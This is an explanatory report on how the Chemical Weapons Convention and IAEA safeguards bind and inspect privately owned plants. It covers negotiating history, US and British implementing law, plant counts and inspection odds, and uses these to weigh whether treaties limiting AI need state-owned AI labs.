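# International inspection of private chemical and nuclear industry, and what it shows about verifying private AI development

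## What is in dispute about private AI companies and treaty inspection?

International inspectors regularly enter factories and power plants that private companies own. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and subjects the civilian chemical industry to reporting and inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies nuclear safeguards to confirm that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Both systems target weapons that governments build, but they cover commercial sites because ordinary industry uses many of the same chemicals and the same uranium.

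Private AI companies and treaty inspection both come up often in arguments about limiting AI by treaty. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for AI (Klyman and Piliero, *AI and the A-bomb*, 2024). In 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, invoked the IAEA while suggesting a system of global governance that might include China (*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, The Cairo Review). In May 2026 the Chinese government announced that the American and Chinese presidents had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments (*China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Geopolitechs).

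Any limits from such talks would fall mainly on companies. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models built by firms in 2023 and two built by governments. The dispute is about whether a government can make promises on behalf of those firms.

### The claim and the reply

Some people argue that a government can't promise other states limits on AI, or can't do so credibly, while private firms develop it. They say a government can promise only what it controls, and private firms decide for themselves which models to train and how fast. A foreign government would have to check every firm and also believe that its treaty partner could stop any of them. They conclude that a state must take over AI development and run it as one national project before it can offer other states real limits.

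This argument is hard to find in print in full, and mostly appears in pieces in works about something else. The best known is *IV. The Project*, a 2024 essay in Situational Awareness by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at an AI lab. Aschenbrenner expects the US government to take charge of building superintelligence (AI much smarter than people), and one reason given is that only a government can "forge (and enforce) a nonproliferation regime for the rest of the world." That is a treaty argument of a sort, but it concerns the US policing other countries and doesn't address whether they could inspect the US. The essay argues mainly from espionage, safety and the danger of leaving such power with chief executives.

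Klyman and Piliero write that even governments that impose harsh restrictions "lack a monopoly on the chips, talent, and scientific knowhow" behind advanced models. They would rather make countries answer for what their companies do than have governments acquire such a monopoly.

The link to treaties is clearest in informal discussion. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, saw a decent chance that governments would be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across the board, and asked how they might cooperate. In a comment on the essay, a reader argued for government development on the grounds that the two parties to an arms race between the United States and China can bargain repeatedly and punish each other's lapses. The reader thought cooperation would be much harder among many unregulated private developers, who face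 a many-player prisoner's dilemma in which each gains by not cooperating, although all lose if nobody cooperates. This comparison leaves out private developers under a strict national law.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a merged project with several competing ones and leans, with much uncertainty, against merging. One commenter on the essay's forum copy argues that a single project is easier to stop because fewer people need to be convinced that a pause is wise. The commenter concedes that the government could also find it easy to pause many projects if it regulated and oversaw them all heavily.

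Open calls for nationalization tend to rest on grounds other than treaty inspection. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) calls on the American left to expropriate the AI companies, and appeals to readers' lives, jobs and freedom. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) comes closer to the treaty question. It would give a hypothetical government project its own team to develop ways of verifying international limits, but takes no position on whether the government should create the project.

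The reply is that legal authority over a company is enough, as the chemical and nuclear treaties show by binding private industry without state ownership. This side has published more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, has the United States and China leading a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence. It cites the American law that carries out the CWC as a precedent for restricting private industry. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses the chemical inspection system as a model for tracking compute, meaning the computing work behind an AI model or the chips that do it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) pairs regulation at home with an international monitoring agency. The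 paper also criticizes corporate control, arguing that companies are less secure than states and lack legitimacy for decisions that affect everyone, but it warns that a national project would concentrate power and could undermine democracy. A person can therefore accept that legal authority is enough and still want AI out of purely private hands.

### Degrees of state control

Strictly, nationalization means state ownership or direct state command of AI development. People use the word much more loosely, which makes claims about it look stronger or weaker than they are.

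Under state ownership, the government buys or seizes a company or builds its own laboratory. A milder version is a minority stake, such as the one the US government has taken in the chipmaker Intel. The Cairo Review reports that in June 2026 President Trump showed interest in similar stakes in the leading AI labs.

Under command, the government takes over a company's decisions but leaves its shareholders in place. The main American instrument is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that it lets the executive control how the market distributes essential materials and services, and compel companies to accept contracts "necessary and appropriate to promote the national defense". The government might use it to monopolize the computing resources that large training runs need, which would in effect ban such runs outside its own project. Whether the law reaches that far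 in practice is disputed, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

A licence interferes less, because the company chooses what to build but needs the state's permission at set points, such as before releasing a model. American nuclear power plants operate this way under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Klyman and Piliero note that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a similar arrangement for AI.

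A contract makes the state a customer, though a large enough customer can come close to commanding the company. Aschenbrenner writes that the project he expects "doesn't need to look like literal nationalization," and compares it to the Defense Department's dealings with Boeing and Lockheed Martin. But he also expects the labs to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his) into a joint venture that would function as part of the national security state.

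The claim under test combines state control of AI projects with centralizing them into one, and an argument for either doesn't automatically support the other. A state could own five rival laboratories, or leave a single private monopoly alone. Forethought similarly argues that heavy government involvement does not require a single project, since defence contracts and public-private partnerships can serve the same ends.

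At the end of 2026, companies still build the frontier models in both the United States and China. The leading American developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet's Google DeepMind, and xAI, now SpaceX's AI division. Private investors and public shareholders own them, but the US government has become more involved. An executive order of June 2026 rejected licensing but set up a voluntary 30-day channel through which developers can show the government a model before release. The government also directed a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 after reports that users could get round its safeguards. The Cairo Review found it unclear who had the authority to make that decision. It describes China's developers as private and quasi-private firms. Alibaba is a listed company, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. The Chinese state steers these firms through model registration,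 procurement, the allocation of computing power and partnerships with state-owned enterprises. It also issues binding rules, which by 2026 covered the labelling of AI-generated content and companion chatbots, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). The Cairo Review judges China to be farther from formal nationalization than many American analysts assume, but closer to state steering than the United States is.

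### How a treaty reaches a company

A treaty like the CWC binds the countries that join it, which are called state parties. Each state party answers to the others, but the companies in its territory do not. A chemical manufacturer cannot sign the CWC, and international inspectors cannot fine one.

The duty therefore reaches companies through national law. The state party accepts an obligation, such as reporting every plant of a certain kind and admitting inspectors to it, and writes that obligation into national law, with penalties. A government office, called the National Authority under the CWC, then collects the figures from companies, passes them to the international body and escorts the inspectors. A company that refuses to admit inspectors breaks its own country's law, and its own government has to deal with it. If the government doesn't, the other parties have a complaint against it.

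Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, points out that the international chemical weapons inspectorate has 193 member states behind it and still cannot compel "a private company in San Francisco" to hand over its evaluations of an AI model. But a private chemical maker in the same city, if it handles enough of the listed chemicals, must report under American law and may have to admit inspectors. The two are treated differently because the Chemical Weapons Convention contains duties about chemicals and none about AI models, so Sofi's example does not support the case for nationalizing AI companies.

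Treaties can also assign responsibility without inspectors. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, countries are responsible for the activities of their commercial entities in space. Klyman and Piliero argue that this gives governments a reason to make private firms behave responsibly.

The weak point in treaty inspection of private AI companies is the state that stands between the inspectors and the firms. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls for "counterpart capacity" in Washington and Beijing, meaning institutions on each side that can evaluate models and speak with authority. Neither side has that yet. The American evaluation process is voluntary and incomplete, and Beijing has no clearly empowered evaluator of frontier AI. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* imagines China signing an AI treaty and its regulators at first following it, until labs and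 local officials together nudge them into bending the requirements. This seems to conflict with the common view that Beijing can order its companies to do anything, but both may be true, because a state can have enormous power over firms and still lack a regulator independent enough to use that power against firms the state favours. State ownership of the labs might not help, because the pressure on the regulator would then come from inside the government.

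### Verification, enforcement and the two agencies

Verification means checking, through reports, instruments and visits, whether the parties to an agreement keep its rules. It normally begins with a declaration, a state's formal report of the sites, materials and activities that the agreement covers. Inspectors then compare the declaration with what they find in records and equipment, and may take samples. Most visits are routine inspections, which take place regularly at declared sites and imply no suspicion. The CWC also lets a state party that suspects a violation demand a challenge inspection at any site in another state party, declared or not. Challenge inspections are needed because a country that wants to cheat is unlikely to declare the site where it does so.

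The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, verifies that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) destroy the weapons and weapons plants they declare. It also inspects civilian industry. It began in 1997, when the treaty came into force, and has 193 member states. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies for AI governance, adds that the OPCW trains specialists in chemical safety and that the conference of its members may suspend a state's rights if the state does not address a breach.

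The IAEA, in Vienna, opened in 1957, a year after governments agreed on its statute, and now has about 180 member states. It promotes civilian nuclear energy and guards against its misuse. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons accept the agency's safeguards, came into force only in 1970. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, If Anyone Builds It's proposal for an AI ban, notes that the agency and the treaty were created separately. An inspectorate and the main prohibition it checks can therefore come from different treaties, years apart.

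Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW can punish a violator by itself beyond limited measures such as suspension, so enforcement depends on governments. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) describes how this has worked in practice. When the IAEA found Iran in breach in the 2000s, it reported the matter to the UN Security Council, and the sanctions that followed led to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The United States left that deal in 2018 after a change of president. The OPCW suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but harsher measures stalled in the Security Council, where Russia backed Syria and holds a veto. The inspectors had done their part in both cases, but Russia's own case stopped before the question of punishment arose. The United States determined in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but the OPCW had opened no official investigation by that November,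 when Wasil wrote.

None of these disputes depended on whether a factory was private, so some of what people dislike about treaties with great powers would remain even if governments owned every AI lab.

### What would count as evidence

The reply holds only if inspectors have visited private sites in practice. If they had visited only state arsenals and laboratories, there would be no precedent for inspecting companies, and if companies had admitted them rarely or only to harmless rooms, the precedent would be weak. How often inspectors come, what they may see and which countries admit them matter more than the treaty texts. The nuclear-armed states matter most because they include the United States and China.

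Access is of little use to inspectors if cheating can go unnoticed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* credits the OPCW with a system that "makes it difficult for states to maintain covert chemical weapons programs without detection." R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* is far more pessimistic about AI. It describes two ways an agreement can fail: a party leaves openly and builds what it likes, or it stays in and builds in secret. It expects both to be serious problems for AI agreements, because verification is difficult and defection is easy. Its example of open exit is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battleship tonnage of five naval powers and failed even though governments owned the fleets. Cases of secret evasion are more relevant here, especially whether private firms did the hiding and who discovered it.

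Another dispute is whether AI is enough like chemicals or uranium for the lessons of inspecting those industries to apply. Klyman and Piliero think the differences outweigh the similarities. Moving a reactor or a set of centrifuges across a border is hard to hide, whereas anyone can copy a model once its developer has released it openly. There is also no clear line between peaceful and harmful models, as there is between civilian reactors and bomb programmes. But they also point out that bombs and advanced models both need scarce physical inputs, and the United States and China together control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of the computing power that AI requires. If inspection works in the chemical and nuclear industries because inspectors can find and measure physical things, it is a much better precedent for chips than for finished models.

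## Why did chemical companies accept international inspectors, and what law obliges them?

Private factories came under the CWC late in its negotiation, after an American draft that largely left them out. For most of the talks, which began in the late 1960s, the two Cold War blocs disagreed about whether to allow foreign inspectors. The only international checks in a 1972 Soviet-bloc draft were consultation and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Western governments wanted compulsory visits, partly because a weapons plant looks much like a peaceful chemical plant and satellites can't tell them apart, according to UNIDIR's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), a guide to the talks written around 1989 and since put online.

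### The American draft of 1984

In April 1984 George Bush, then the US vice president, took a complete draft treaty to the negotiating conference in Geneva. Its inspection rules are remembered as "anytime, anywhere", but the inspections a country could not refuse covered only military sites and others that its government owned or controlled. Vicente Berasategui, a senior official of the conference, described the same scope in an article that year, now on vLex. A separate article of the draft let a country refuse inspection of any other site, including an ordinary private factory.

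The Americans drew this line because of the Fourth Amendment to their constitution, which protects people and companies from "unreasonable searches and seizures". According to UNIDIR, the drafters limited compulsory inspections to places where they thought a search would count as reasonable.

The Soviet government saw the line between government-owned and private chemical plants as a trick. *To Ban Chemical Weapons*, a 1984 Soviet booklet on the Marxists Internet Archive, calls it an "absolutely unacceptable condition especially for socialist states", because the government owned every such plant in those states, while most American ones were private. It says that when a journalist at a Washington press conference asked whether the rule would open every Soviet plant but none of the Olin company's, the State Department's spokesman had no coherent answer. The booklet is propaganda, and it weakens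 its own case by also complaining that the draft would send inspectors on regular visits to peaceful chemical plants. But its complaint about the compulsory short-notice inspections was fair, since they applied to state-owned factories and not to private ones.

In April 1986 the United States extended the compulsory inspections in its draft treaty to private plants that supplied goods or services to a government. The Soviet Union wanted every private installation covered, including the foreign plants of American multinationals, and was still asking for this in September 1989. By then the Soviet bloc had dropped its earlier resistance to compulsory inspection. The treaty that negotiators finished in September 1992 lets a member demand an inspection at any site in another member's territory, whoever owns it. Its rules on private plants are closer to what Moscow asked for than to the first American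 draft.

So private ownership was an obstacle for several years, which supports the view that it makes treaties harder. The specific problem was a rule about searches, though, and the negotiators found wording to deal with it without changing who owned the plants.

### What the industry wanted

*The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reports that American makers of war gases lobbied successfully to stop the Senate from ratifying the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of these gases in war. Later, public anger over napalm and Agent Orange during the Vietnam War persuaded chemical manufacturers that military work could ruin their reputation.

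From 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association supported a global ban on chemical weapons. Its 180 member companies owned more than 90 percent of American chemical capacity. They no longer made chemical weapons, so they had no sales to lose. They also expected to get a better treaty by helping to write it, and they knew that opposing it would look bad.

The companies' acceptance of inspectors is weaker evidence of goodwill than it first appears. They lost nothing from the ban on chemical weapons, so the inspections were their only burden. When some of them still had war gases to sell, they fought an earlier treaty that, as The Trench (1997) notes, had no means of verification.

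Their support also came with conditions. Carnahan's 1991 law article, *Chemical Arms Control, Trade Secrets, and the Constitution*, reports that the association feared inspectors would take trade secrets, a loss it thought could cripple even a giant company. A group of executives from ten large companies worked on the problem for the association and met regularly with American officials.

In September 1989 the Australian government hosted a conference of governments and industry in Canberra. About 400 delegates came from more than 60 countries, and the companies represented held about 95 percent of the world's chemical production capacity. Trade associations from the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and Western Europe jointly promised to work with governments for a ban on chemical weapons. The conference also led to an industry forum that met regularly in Geneva and helped shape the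 procedures for inspecting commercial plants.

In June 1991 the American association and its foreign counterparts asked the negotiators to make every plant able to produce weapon agents or their ingredients subject to random inspection. At the time, the draft focused on plants making chemicals with known weapons uses, and most of those plants were in Western countries. The proposal would spread the burden across more countries and make it riskier for a government to hide weapons work in an ordinary factory. The negotiators widened the system, but by less than the industry had asked. The US government at first backed the idea, but then grew worried about routine visits to sensitive military sites that held the chemicals. Some developing countries also wanted a narrower rule to protect their young chemical industries.

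Governments tested the inspection procedures before they agreed to them. By 1993 they had held more than 200 national trial inspections at government and industrial sites, and the papers of the Conference on Disarmament list reports from countries including Egypt and France. The first American trial at a company plant took place in February 1989 at Akzo Chemicals in West Virginia, which made a chemical that can be turned into nerve agent. In March 1990 a second team rehearsed the whole sequence at the Alcolac plant in Baltimore, from a mock declaration to a routine inspection. That September, a trial at a Monsanto herbicide plant in Louisiana rehearsed a challenge inspection, with access negotiated on site.

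The companies agreed to report their production annually and admit foreign officials, some from rival economies, mostly at their own expense. They obtained advance notice of visits, a limit of two routine visits a year at most plants, and a cap on the length of each visit. *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Standfield, 2021) also attributes the treaty's confidentiality rules to industry's concerns. Some companies also hoped that exporting would become easier, because governments might relax controls on chemical sales to countries that joined the treaty and complied with it.

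### How many plants, and at what cost

The Office of Technology Assessment expected the treaty to impose at least some duty on most American chemical manufacturers. The treaty sorts the chemicals it names into three schedules, from weapon agents in Schedule 1 to widely traded industrial chemicals in Schedule 3. It also covers plants that make unlisted organic chemicals in bulk. FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a law firm's 1997 advice to clients, gives later and mostly lower government estimates.

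| Chemicals | Office of Technology Assessment, 1993 | FindLaw, 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | A few drug companies | About 10 companies |
| Schedule 2 | 200 to 300 plants | About 100 facilities |
| Schedule 3 | About 1,000 plants | About 1,000 firms |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | At least 10,000 plants | About 3,000 manufacturers |

The 1993 study gave no total cost for the industry. After the first American trial, the company estimated that it had spent 100 hours of work and $10,000 on preparation, though industry representatives doubted that a real inspection would cost the same. The Defense Department estimated $200,000 to $500,000 for a large site with secret defence work, because staff would need to train escorts and cover equipment. The Office of Technology Assessment thought those figures might be too high, partly because some of the spending would happen only once. For comparison,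 American chemical companies spent about $4.9 billion complying with environmental rules in 1992.

Large companies expected to need few or no extra staff. Small ones had more to worry about, because some would have to file detailed production reports for the first time, and companies that make small batches to order would have to amend their forecasts often. Many didn't know the treaty applied to them. The government invited 2,400 companies to seminars in early 1993, and 110 took part.

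### From a state's promise to a company's duty

The drafters of the CWC based each state's duties on where something is and largely ignored who owns it. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that negotiators could not agree whether a state "controls" a chemical agent developed by a company that it partly owns in another country. They instead made each state responsible for everything the treaty covers in any place under its jurisdiction or control, "regardless of who owns or possesses the objects." The United States is therefore responsible for foreign-owned plants on its soil, which made about a third of U.S. chemical output in the early 1990s. It is not responsible in the same way for an American company's plant abroad, although it must prohibit its citizens from breaking the treaty anywhere.

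Each state then passes the duty on through its own law, and the treaty requires that law to make violations a crime for people and companies. Criminal law matters because a company could make chemical weapons for a foreign buyer without its own government's knowledge, and only that government could prosecute it.

### The constitutional objection

In the United States, that national law had to comply with the Fourth Amendment. A government search usually needs a warrant from a judge, who must first find probable cause, meaning a fair likelihood that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. Routine OPCW visits aren't based on suspicion, so they could never meet that test. In *Harmonizing the Chemical Weapons Convention with the United States Constitution* (1992), Stockton and the lawyers Edward Tanzman and Barry Kellman warned that a company could sue and that a court might strike the inspections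 down. They argued that the inspections would count as acts of the US government even though foreigners carried them out.

Lawyers proposed two ways around the problem, both taken from domestic safety inspections. One relied on a Supreme Court doctrine about heavily regulated industries. In 1981 the Court had allowed mine inspections without warrants, because mining was notoriously dangerous and the law fixed how often inspectors came. Tanzman doubted that the chemical industry was regulated heavily enough to qualify. The government could have changed that by inspecting thousands of plants itself, but this would have been expensive and very unpopular with companies.

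The other was the administrative warrant, which the Court had approved in 1978 for workplace safety inspections. A judge can issue one without any sign of wrongdoing if the government chose the site under a neutral plan. Critics replied that OPCW visits were less regular than domestic inspections, and that the choice of plants depended partly on how easily someone could misuse them. Supporters expected courts to be more lenient with a treaty.

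Challenge inspections were harder to reconcile with the Fourth Amendment, because they rest on suspicion and an administrative warrant can't be used to look for a suspected violation. American negotiators therefore secured a clause that lets a country take account of its constitutional duties on searches when it grants access for these inspections. The Office of Technology Assessment noted the odd result that the treaty allowed for the Fourth Amendment in the inspections Americans feared most, but not in most routine ones.

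### The American act of 1998

The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997 despite strong opposition. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Spring, 1996), a brief for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had called the treaty "a bad deal for America". The senators attached conditions, one of which held that national export controls on chemicals were compatible with the treaty. President Clinton certified this the next day, according to the Acronym Institute. Congress then took another eighteen months to pass the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, which uses administrative warrants.

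An inspection under the act begins when the US National Authority sends written notice to the plant's owner and operator. The government must then ask for consent, which the company may withhold "for any reason or no reason." If the company consents, the government doesn't need a warrant.

If a company refuses an inspection, the government applies to a federal magistrate judge for a warrant, normally without the company present. For a routine inspection, it requests an administrative warrant and submits sworn statements that include how the OPCW chose the site. For a challenge inspection, it needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause. If a judge refused to issue a criminal warrant, the United States could cite the treaty's clause on constitutional duties.

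Once an inspection has legal authority, anyone who wilfully blocks or delays it breaks the law. The act set civil penalties of up to $25,000 for each violation, with each day counted as a separate violation, and up to $5,000 for failures in reporting or record-keeping. A person who knowingly commits either offence can go to prison for up to a year. Making or using a chemical weapon can bring a prison sentence of any length, or life imprisonment or the death penalty if someone dies as a result.

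Congress added protections for companies beyond the warrant. Staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not accompany the inspectors, which addresses companies' fear that an arms inspection would become a general search for violations. Companies can also claim damages from the US government for harm that inspectors do. In their study, Stockton, Tanzman and Kellman had recommended requiring defence contractors to give up their constitutional objections as a condition of their contracts. Congress instead barred the government from demanding such a waiver from anyone.

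Two further provisions limit the inspectors. The president may refuse an inspection of any facility in the United States if the inspection could threaten national security. Samples that inspectors collect in the country may not be analyzed in a laboratory abroad.

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997 and gave each member 30 days from then to declare its industrial plants. The United States was a full member from the start, but the Commerce Department did not issue its detailed rules for industry until the end of December 1999. For more than two years, the country had no working system for imposing the treaty's duties on private companies.

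### What *Bond v. United States* decided

The act's best-known court case arose from a personal dispute, not from a factory. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, put toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the act's ban on using chemical weapons, and she received a six-year sentence.

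In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Bond. The majority held that Congress had not clearly meant the ban to cover a local assault of the kind that state courts ordinarily handle. It therefore did not decide whether Congress can use a treaty to pass laws that would otherwise be beyond its power, and it left in place *Missouri v. Holland*, the 1920 decision that held Congress can. Three justices would have held that the Constitution did not allow the ban to reach Bond's conduct.

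The ruling did not affect inspections, company reports or warrants. Even if the Supreme Court later overruled *Missouri v. Holland*, the rules for chemical plants would probably stand, because Congress can regulate commercial manufacturing without a treaty. The Court has never ruled on an OPCW inspection, so the administrative warrant rests on cases about domestic safety law.

### Britain and India

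Britain's Chemical Weapons Act of 1996 applies more directly to companies. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), companies, universities and individuals that work with certain toxic chemicals must provide information when the minister asks for it and admit OPCW inspectors. Making, holding or using the most dangerous chemicals also requires a licence. Inspectors can enter with a minister's written authorisation, without a judge's approval, and obstructing them is an offence. The department deals with about 350 organisations a year. From 1997 to 2025 the OPCW made 149 inspections in Britain in the categories for Schedule 2, Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals, which cover most of industry. Three of the five inspections in 2025 were at plants making unlisted chemicals, and at one of them the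 inspectors took and analysed samples.

Section 3 of India's act of 2000 gives listed articles of the treaty the force of law in India. The text published by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention reproduces those articles in a schedule, including the duty to destroy any chemical weapons in a place under India's jurisdiction. The American act translates the treaty into domestic procedure and adds limits of its own, so the two laws differ in what binds companies.

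### Do the American exceptions weaken the precedent?

The warrant rule does little to hinder routine inspections of private plants. A company can refuse entry, but the government can then get a warrant on modest grounds and fine the company if it still resists. Britain, which has nuclear weapons and a large private chemical industry, manages without the warrant step.

The ban on exporting samples does more harm. Inspectors can usually test on site, but the Office of Technology Assessment describes how a cheater might defeat these tests by decontaminating the equipment or running a closely related commercial chemical through the same reactors. To counter this, the treaty lets inspectors send samples to outside laboratories. The United States has had its own OPCW-accredited laboratories, which could still analyze samples further, but other countries would have to trust results from the country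 under inspection.

The president's power to refuse is the most serious exception, because the treaty contains no general right to turn inspectors away on security grounds. It instead offers managed access, which lets a site hide unrelated secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. In 1984 the United States asked for inspections that nobody could refuse, but its own 1998 law let the president refuse them. Any other government could copy the provision. It has mattered less than it might have because no country requested a challenge inspection during the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows how the United States would respond to one.

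The president can veto an inspection, while companies can only require the government to get a warrant. If the government owned every chemical plant in the country, the Fourth Amendment would no longer be an obstacle, because it doesn't protect the government from searches of its own property, but the president could still refuse the inspection.

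## Which chemical plants are covered, and how likely is a visit?

National laws require a chemical company to file reports and admit inspectors only if it handles certain chemicals in large enough amounts. But the CWC bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, in any amount, so it forbids far more than OPCW inspectors routinely check.

### What the ban covers

The treaty counts a toxic chemical, or an ingredient for making one, as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or research, and keeps only types and amounts that fit that purpose. This rule, called the general purpose criterion, stops a government from evading the ban with a poison that the negotiators had not thought of.

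The rule came up in February 2026, when five European governments announced that tests on samples from the body of Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, showed poisoning with epibatidine. The toxin comes from a South and Central American frog, and chemists have also made it since the 1990s while looking for new painkillers. It is deadlier than the nerve agent VX but appears on none of the treaty's lists. Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, replied that any toxic chemical used to kill people is a chemical weapon, whatever its origin. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) records the exchange.

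Waterworks and factories everywhere use chlorine, but using it as a weapon breaks the treaty, as Syrian government forces did when they dropped cylinders of it on towns during the civil war. A factory that makes only chlorine still has nothing to report to the OPCW and never receives a routine visit, because chlorine is on none of the lists and is not an organic (carbon-based) chemical.

### The schedules and the tonnages

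Routine inspection needs categories that a company can check its own output against. The categories are the three schedules of listed chemicals and the plants that make unlisted organic chemicals in bulk, which the OPCW calls other chemical production facilities (OCPFs). The thresholds below are yearly amounts from the treaty's verification annex.

| Category | Example and civilian use | Triggers a report | Opens the plant to inspection |
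|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Nitrogen mustard, a blister agent and a drug for some lymphomas | More than 100 g for medicine or research; any amount for work on protection against chemical weapons | Same as for a report |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas, used in inks and dyes | More than 1 tonne | More than 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War, used to make plastics | More than 30 tonnes | More than 200 tonnes |
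| OCPF | Methanol, a fuel and raw material | More than 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | More than 200 tonnes |

Schedule 1 also limits each country to a total of one tonne of these chemicals, for any purpose. Three highly toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 have much lower thresholds than the table gives for the rest of the list. For one of them, the incapacitating agent BZ, a plant must report above 1 kg and can be inspected above 10 kg.

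The Schedule 2 thresholds cover making, processing or consuming a chemical, while the Schedule 3 and OCPF thresholds cover only production. A company that buys phosgene and turns it into plastic therefore has no Schedule 3 plant to declare. Organic chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine have a lower reporting threshold because these elements occur in nerve agents and mustard gas, so a plant that already handles them would be easier to convert to making weapons. Plants that make only hydrocarbons or only explosives are exempt.

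### How many plants, and how many visits

By the end of 2024, governments had declared 5,502 plants, and 5,072 of these were large enough to inspect, according to the OPCW (2025). The inspectable plants were in 80 of the 193 member countries.

| Category | Declared, end of 2024 | Open to inspection | Visits in 2024 | Share visited in 2024 | Visits in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 11 |
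| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 | 18% | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 | 3% | 10 |
| OCPF | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 | 3% | 130 |
| Total | 5,502 | 5,072 | 200 | 4% | 200 |

OCPFs make up 88 percent of the plants open to inspection. By 2024, countries worldwide had declared fewer than half as many OCPFs as the Office of Technology Assessment forecast for the United States alone. The forecast was probably much too high, though undeclared plants would also lower the count. The OPCW classifies plants by chemical, not by owner, so these totals include both private and state-owned plants.

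The counts are only as accurate as the lists that governments send in. The OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) shows that 88 countries reported activities for 2023, and 68 of them met the deadline. Ten were more than a month late. Eight other countries had reported activities for the previous year but sent nothing for 2023, so the OPCW wrote to ask whether they still had anything to declare.

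Trade records offer a partial check, because both the exporting and the importing country report shipments of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. For 2023, the two countries' figures did not match in 567 of the 807 larger transfers. A mismatch can be innocent, as when a shipment leaves in December and arrives in January, but when 70 percent of these transfers are mismatched, there is little chance of spotting a suspicious one. No such check exists for the unlisted chemicals that OCPFs make. Errors can also send inspectors to plants that don't qualify for inspection, as happened on three trips to OCPFs in 2024.

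If a government leaves a plant off its list, the plant will not get a routine visit. Only a challenge inspection could then force access, and no country requested one in 2024.

### How the OPCW chooses

There are few enough Schedule 1 plants for the OPCW to visit them all often. It ranks Schedule 2 plants by risk, taking into account how dangerous the chemical is, what equipment the plant has and what the plant does. Higher-risk plants should get more frequent visits. The ranking method is still under discussion, and the OPCW consulted member countries about it in 2024.

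A computer makes a weighted random choice among Schedule 3 plants and OCPFs. The treaty's two main weighting factors are a fair spread of visits across the world and what the OPCW knows about each plant. A plant that could switch easily to weapons work should therefore come up more often than one that makes a single bulk product. Plants that inspectors have already visited come up less often. If a site belongs to both categories, a visit under one counts for the other.

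Because plants are drawn at random, neither a company nor its government can know in which years a plant will not be inspected. But the draw also sends inspectors to plants that pose little risk, because most of the plants in it are ordinary factories. The OPCW keeps those visits short to limit the inspector time they take. An OCPF visit in 2024 took about eight inspector-days (one inspector-day is one inspector working for one day), compared with 18 for a Schedule 2 plant. OCPFs received 69 percent of the visits and took up 51 percent of the inspectors' time.

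### Working out the odds

In 2024 inspectors visited 137 of the 4,441 OCPFs open to inspection, or 3.1 percent. At that rate, if every plant had the same chance of a visit each year, a given plant would have about a 27 percent chance of at least one visit in ten years. If the OPCW never returned to a plant until it had visited all the others, the chance would be 31 percent, and visiting every OCPF once would take more than 32 years.

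Schedule 3 plants were slightly less likely to be inspected, with a 2.7 percent chance in 2024 and about a 24 percent chance over ten years, although they handle chemicals that negotiators thought dangerous enough to list. A Schedule 2 plant could expect an inspection every five or six years on average, and sooner if it ranked high for risk.

Whether a 3 percent chance of inspection each year is enough depends on the cheater's aim. Someone who needs an OCPF for two years of secret weapons work faces about a 6 percent chance of a visit in that time, and the inspector would still have to notice something wrong. If a large programme uses ten such plants in the same year, the chance that inspectors visit at least one of them that year is 27 percent. Inspections at this rate are therefore better at discouraging a large arsenal spread through ordinary industry than at catching one small workshop.

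### Why the largest industries face lower odds

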